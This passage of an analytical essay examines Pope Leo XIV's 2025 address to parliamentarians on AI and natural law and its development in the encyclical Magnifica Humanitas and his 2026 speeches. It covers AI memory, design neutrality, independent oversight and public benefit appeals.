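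Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration, according to the historian Samuel Moyn in *On the champions of human rights*, though popular accounts can make him sound like one of its drafters. He was connected with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which surveyed thinkers about human rights in 1947–48, and he wrote the introduction to the 1949 volume *Human Rights: Comments and Interpretations*. A well-known later history relied on that volume for its chapter on UNESCO's philosophers, according to Stanford University Press' *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*. Maritain's remark is therefore better evidence of one philosopher's explanation of the agreement than of how diplomats reached it.

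Still, it suggests that the Universal Declaration, which Leo mentions in the same speech, is a better shared reference point. Its Article 10 gives everyone a right to a fair hearing when a tribunal determines their rights and obligations. A legislator could cite that article to defend the 30-day appeal without mentioning Aquinas.

This would not satisfy the International Theological Commission, which praises the Declaration but doubts that a search for minimal consensus "conducted on the parliamentary model" can give law an absolute foundation. Even legislators who feel they can do without such a foundation need reasons when a new case comes up, because people extend a right according to why they accepted it. Those who value hearings because they correct mistakes might let a program decide the woman's appeal, while those who value hearings as a form of respect might insist on a person. The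 two groups could agree about hearings for decades and not notice this difference until an agency bought such a program.

### "Static memory"

Leo's argument about memory might help with the question of the human official. He contrasted AI's "static memory" with human memory, and referred his listeners to Francis's G7 speech on this point.

The phrase "static memory" does not occur in the English text of Francis's speech, and neither does the word "memory", so the phrase should not be quoted as his. Francis described AI as improving through "self-learning" and the "self-modification of its calculation processes", which sounds like the opposite of static. The citation comes after Leo's sentence about human memory and begins with "cf.", so it may only point to a related idea. The closest one is probably Francis's claim that generative AI only rearranges existing content and so is not really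 "generative". Leo drew a similar contrast when he called *human* memory "generative".

Whether the phrase is accurate depends on which part of an AI system it describes. A language model consists largely of *weights*, the numbers that developers adjust during training. These usually stay fixed while people use the model, so in this sense Leo was right. If parliament changes the rules for housing benefit after training ends, the weights will still reflect the old rules.

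But the model also uses a *context window*, the text it can process at one time, such as the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. If the woman gives her new address after moving house, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation. Each message changes the context, and a new conversation normally starts without the earlier text.

Developers have built ways around that limit. With *stored memory*, software saves notes or past conversations outside the model and adds the relevant parts to the context later. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to users' past conversations in April 2025, two months before Leo's speech. With *retrieval*, the system searches a database or the web and gives the model the results, which could include the new benefit rules. A system can therefore retain the woman's address and apply this year's law even though its weights have not changed.

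Researchers in *continual learning* want to go further and let models update their weights from new experience. Developers can already retrain or fine-tune a model on new data, but they normally do so in separate rounds. One obstacle to learning continuously is "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new material makes a model worse at things it could do before. If models learned continuously in ordinary use, even their weights would no longer be "static".

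So "static memory" fairly describes most models' weights but is misleading for the products people use. The difference matters for privacy law because an agency can delete a stored note about the woman fairly easily, while removing her details from a model's weights is much harder. A lawmaker who thought of AI memory as one fixed store might well write a deletion rule that covers only the notes.

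### Memory and meaning

Leo also claims that human memory joins past, present and future in a search for meaning, and this claim does not depend on the points above. Cavedon connects the passage with Augustine, a philosopher of memory who inspired Leo's religious order. In the *Confessions*, Augustine located past, present and future in the mind, as memory, attention and expectation.

On this view, remembering is part of living a life. A widow who remembers her husband may grieve, regret a quarrel or decide to keep a promise she made to him. A program could store the date of his death, bring it up tactfully and update its weights every night, and Leo could still say that the death meant nothing to the program. The disagreement is philosophical, like the one over the account of intelligence in *Antiqua et Nova*, so neither better engineering alone nor the limits of the AI systems of 2025 could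 settle it. Leo could have left out the word "static" without weakening his argument.

He also exaggerated when he said that the two kinds of memory are "in no way comparable". People can compare their capacity and accuracy, and human memory often does worse. Its creativity can be a serious fault in a witness, though it is welcome in a novelist, and a benefits office should want its records to stay static until someone corrects them.

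The claim about meaning can offer a reason for the disputed step in the housing case. If Leo is right, an official who has worried about rent or seen a relative lose a home can understand what the refusal means to the woman in a way that no program can. Legislators who accept this have grounds to require a person at the appeal even if software makes fewer mistakes. They would also have to give the official enough time to listen to her and the power to overturn the decision.

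## From the address to the encyclical and back to lawmakers, 2025-2026

Reporters disagreed about which part of the June speech was most newsworthy. Reuters' *Pope Leo urges politicians to respond to challenges posed by AI* (2025) opened with AI and called its effect on younger people "a prime concern", although Leo mentioned the young only briefly. Arab News' *Pope Leo warns politicians of the challenges posed by AI* (2025) is the same report under another headline. Reuters also ended the line about tools with "or even to replace them", which is probably how that variant spread.

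Catholic News Agency also led with AI, but made the speech sound more negative than it was. The agency reported in its first sentence that the Pope had warned "especially" of a threat to human dignity. Leo had said that AI would certainly help society, provided its use respected that dignity.

Other Catholic outlets led with different subjects. Carol Glatz's report for Catholic News Service, which The Record carried, began with the gap between rich and poor. Crux's *Pope Leo says international relations should be based on natural law* (2025) put natural law first. Its headline is slightly inaccurate, since Leo recommended natural law for political activity and legislation, not for diplomacy in particular. AsiaNews' *defending the weak and natural law are paths to good politics* (2025) combined two of his themes. Two weeks later, *Jubilee of Governments* (2025), in the Vatican's own newspaper,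 L'Osservatore Romano, listed all three considerations.

The natural-law passage also interested conservative essayists. *Restoring the Natural Law in the Body Politic*, an essay in Hungarian Conservative, bases its argument on the passage but misattributes the words to Leo XIII in a highlighted quotation.

Cavedon published a more careful commentary four days after the audience. He read the speech through Leo's motto, *In Illo uno unum* ("In the One, we are one"), and presented charity as a response to modern challenges, including extreme wealth, war and AI. This reading makes the speech seem more unified than its text is, but Cavedon was cautious about how much to conclude from it. Leo had been pope for just over a month and came from missionary work, not academic scholarship, so much of his social thought "remains to be elaborated".

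### Looking for the speech's influence

The IPU hosts its own copy of the speech, Leo XIV's *Address of Pope Leo XIV to Members of the International Inter-Parliamentary Union* (2025). But the IPU was already interested in AI before Leo spoke. Its member parliaments had adopted a resolution on AI, democracy, human rights and the rule of law in October 2024, and the Rome conference had already asked for "robust regulation". Further action on AI by the IPU or its members would therefore be weak evidence that he had persuaded them.

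The speech's influence is also hard to trace because Leo proposed no measure. The only good evidence would be a legislator citing the speech as a reason for acting.

The speech left few direct traces in Leo's later texts. None of the 224 notes in his encyclical on AI cites it. When he addressed legislators about AI again in August 2026, he cited Francis, Paul VI and (six times) the encyclical, but not the 2025 speech. Leo repeated many of the speech's ideas, however, and this matters more than citing the speech under the Second Vatican Council's test of how often a pope repeats a teaching.

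Two months after the June audience, Leo drew on natural law again when he told a group of Catholic politicians that human flourishing includes moral and spiritual development. He also complained that the ideal future is often presented as one of "technological convenience" and satisfied consumers, while many people in rich societies are lonely (Clerical Whispers, 2025). He returned to AI over the winter, including in his message for the 2026 World Day of Social Communications, which was about preserving human voices and faces.

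### From "a tool" to "not simply a tool"

Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. He presented it alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical* reports that Olah accepted that companies like his need moral guidance because they face incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". This seems to support regulation more than guidance, since a company may know what the right thing is and still face commercial pressure not to do it.

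In the June address, Leo XIV said that AI "functions as a tool for the good of human beings". In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) writes that technology is "not simply a tool" (paragraph 92) and denies that AI is morally neutral, since its design already embodies choices (paragraph 104). Brockhaus (2026), in *Pope invokes justice to combat ‘anti-human vision’ in AI encyclical*, takes this to mean that asking how people use AI is not enough.

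Suppose one developer trains the housing-benefit program to minimise payments to people who do not qualify, and another trains a version to minimise wrongful refusals. In doubtful cases, the first version will tend to refuse and the second will tend to pay. Even if the official who runs the program has excellent intentions, whether the woman gets her benefit depends partly on an aim the developer chose, possibly years earlier and in another country. A law that regulated only the official's conduct would not cover that choice.

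Leo's view of AI as a "tool" had not really changed. In 2025 he addressed what AI ought to be for, and in 2026 he denied that its moral character depends only on whoever uses it. These views are compatible, just as a hospital exists to heal people but a bad floor plan can make it worse at healing them. He also kept using the word. One part of the encyclical is headed "A valuable tool that requires vigilance", and Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026) reports that he told AI researchers in October that machines are tools, not persons.

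The encyclical extends Leo's condition on AI to the people who build it. In June 2025 he worried only about AI's "employment", and a few days earlier he had told companies that tools draw much of their ethical force from their users' intentions. The concern with builders was new for Leo but not for the Vatican, since Francis had told the G7 that no innovation is neutral and *Antiqua et Nova* had already extended moral judgment to design. The encyclical gives the point more authority. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* calls the move from a departmental note to an encyclical a "leap", because an encyclical has the full weight of the Church's social teaching.

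The claim that AI is not neutral does not settle how much responsibility belongs to designers. A program that only assesses benefit claims leaves its user little discretion, so its makers bear much of the responsibility. A general-purpose chatbot can help one person write a condolence letter and another write a fraudulent email, so the user's intentions matter much more. A legislature that accepts paragraph 104 still has to draw this distinction itself.

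Leo also reworked other material from the address. In paragraphs 54 to 56 of the encyclical, he grounds human rights in human nature, which is close to the natural-law argument he made to the parliamentarians. In paragraphs 98 and 99, he explains machine learning, which he had left out of the address when he used the phrase "static memory".

Augustine's two loves, the selfish and the generous, reappear in paragraph 130 of the encyclical. The address mentioned them in its passage on religious freedom, but the encyclical puts them at the end of a chapter called "Technology and dominance", where the selfish love applies to the power that technology gives some people over others. This makes Augustine more useful to lawmakers, because they can limit a company's power but have little influence over whether its founder loves God.

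### What the encyclical asks governments to do

The address had asked politicians for foresight and a response. Four consecutive paragraphs of the encyclical are more definite:

- **Responsibility (105).** Someone has to answer for what an AI system does.
- **Law and oversight (106).** Governments need strong legal frameworks and overseers who are independent.
- **Values (107).** The public should debate whose values AI systems are aligned to, that is, whose values developers train them to act on.
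- **Data (108).** The law should regulate who owns data.

The first two are familiar from *Antiqua et Nova*, and a legislator can check a bill against them. The legislator can see whether the bill names someone who is liable when the benefits program makes a mistake, and whether the regulator depends on the companies it supervises for its staff and budget.

The paragraph on values goes further. A chatbot's developer decides in advance whether it will decline a question about euthanasia, set out both sides or favour one. A few companies make such decisions for very many people, and Leo is right that this is a public matter. But public control of a chatbot's values could easily turn into government control of what it tells people. Leo's requirement of independent oversight partly addresses this risk, and he later added that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values. These safeguards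 would protect citizens where courts and regulators are independent, but they would do little in a one-party state, whose government could describe its own ideology as the result of public debate.

Data ownership is a more technical problem. Many people can use the same medical record at once without using it up, and one person's genetic data reveals a good deal about their relatives. Ordinary property law suits such data poorly because it usually assumes that one owner can exclude everyone else. The encyclical's chapter on social doctrine includes the universal destination of goods, the teaching that the earth's goods are for everyone, which would seem to favour shared access over private ownership. But shared access conflicts with privacy, and a parliament would have to decide which matters more for each kind of data.

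News coverage of the launch emphasised these demands. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a "dramatic plea for guardrails" so that AI would reduce inequality and poverty, a link Leo had not made in his address to the parliamentarians.

Readers who wanted policy might still have been disappointed. The European Conservative's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* observes that many people had expected precise guidelines on using the technology and got "far more of a catechetical lesson". The encyclical's chapter on technology fits that description, moving from responsibility, transparency and governance to transhumanism (the project of using technology to overcome human limits), the human heart and divine grace.

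Leo XIV's defenders could reply that an encyclical is supposed to supply principles, and that *Rerum Novarum* was not a labour code either. But Leo XIII demanded a wage that could support a thrifty worker, and anyone could compare an actual wage with that standard. Actual arrangements can also be compared reasonably well with "independent oversight". They cannot be compared in this way with "shared standards of social justice", another phrase from paragraph 107, because people who disagree about abortion or taxation disagree about what social justice requires. The phrase depends on the same kind of agreement that Leo XIV had hoped to find in natural law.

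### Speaking to legislators again

On 21 August 2026 Leo received the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting was about human dignity and AI. This time his whole speech was about AI. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, Leo XIV (2026) told the legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He said good legislation should protect users from exploitation, preserve their privacy, make the use of new technologies transparent and ensure that those technologies strengthen democratic institutions. He quoted the encyclical's call for legal frameworks and independent oversight, and said that oversight could work at local, national and international levels.

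Several of these requests fill gaps in the speech of 2025:

| Subject | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Politics "cannot ignore" the challenge | Legal frameworks, transparency and independent oversight |
| Privacy | Probably personal intimacy | Probably data protection, since it appears among rules for technology |
| Work | No mention in the passage on AI | A warning against putting the optimisation of systems above workers' dignity |
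| Inequality | A separate subject from AI | Poorer nations may come to depend on richer ones for technology |
| Young people | "Healthy, fair and sound lifestyles" | Content that "distorts desire"; support for parents as educators |

A legislator who wanted no new rules could have cited the first speech in support, but would have trouble using the second that way. Leo was still not drafting laws. He suggested no penalties, did not distinguish high-risk uses from harmless ones, and again left out autonomous weapons.

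He also left out natural law. Instead he offered the principles of social doctrine, including dignity, the common good and subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them), and called them "the sure criteria for discernment". He probably made the change because the encyclical had given him a text of his own to cite. The audience may have mattered too, since Catholic legislators already accept the Church's social doctrine and he did not need common ground with other religions. But that can't be the whole reason, because he had invoked natural law before Catholic politicians a year earlier.

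That phrase is hard to reconcile with his warning, in the same speech, against letting one ideology dictate the values in AI systems. A secular legislator could fairly ask why Catholic social doctrine should not count as one. Leo could answer that he was telling Catholics how to judge proposals, not asking them to build Catholic doctrine into chatbots. That answer works for transparency and privacy, which people can support without Catholic premises, but less well for his request that legislators "strengthen marriage and families", because people disagree about what a marriage is.

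*Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) put the warnings first, above all the one about "economic colonialism". Leo had spoken of "ideological or economic colonialism", so the headline leaves out the ideological kind. He described a fairly specific form of domination, in which algorithms decide who is seen and who stays invisible, and platforms shape public debate without answering to anyone. A parliament could respond to both, for instance by requiring large platforms to explain how they rank posts.

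### Machines, decisions and institutions

A week later, Leo told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which studies public administration, that a serious problem today is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". Hale (2026) reports this in *Pope Leo XIV to the World’s Governments*, under a headline calling on governments to stop. Leo clearly disapproved of the practice, but the headline presents his description of it as an order.

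"Decisions concerning human life" could mean decisions about who lives and dies, such as a drone's choice of target, or any decision that seriously affects someone's life, such as refusing a housing benefit. Public administrators make far more decisions of the second kind, so the broader reading suits that audience. In October, however, Leo spoke specifically of life-or-death decisions. A law based on that narrower statement would cover weapons and perhaps intensive care, but not housing benefits.

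By September, people were arguing about whether developers should pause their work on AI. Wysocki (2026) points out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo had been talking about a pause long before. Peterson (2026) reports in *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* that, on the flight home from France on 28 September, Leo urged people to act on the dangers of AI without going into "panic mode", saying, "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen." This is close to the "confidence and concern" of 2025, but with more emphasis on the concern.

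His most useful statement on governance came on 30 October, at a Vatican meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced AI. The speech's main point concerned governments at least as much as researchers, though Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* presents it as advice to researchers. According to the Associated Press, Leo said that the ethical principles are already known and that the "most urgent" task is to identify international institutions that can put them into practice. He said people must be able to examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm. He also opposed giving machines legal status.

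Leo thereby largely conceded the complaint that the Vatican had offered principles without a way to enforce them. He was also responding to a problem that no single parliament can solve, which is that developers may leave a country that regulates strictly for one that doesn't. But he did not name an institution, and each candidate has a weakness. A United Nations body would need the consent of the states with the largest AI companies, while a smaller group of willing states would leave some of those companies outside. A national parliament could much more easily meet his demand that people be able to challenge decisions and obtain a remedy. The woman who lost her housing benefit would need a right of appeal and compensation for wrongful refusal, both of which her own legislature could provide.

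On 2 December Leo met Nobel Peace laureates who had come to Rome to discuss nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates* quotes him as encouraging them to keep working so that AI "may become an instrument of peace". The phrase describes AI as a tool, and "may become" makes clear that he was describing a goal. The official English text of the June 2025 address had left that unclear.
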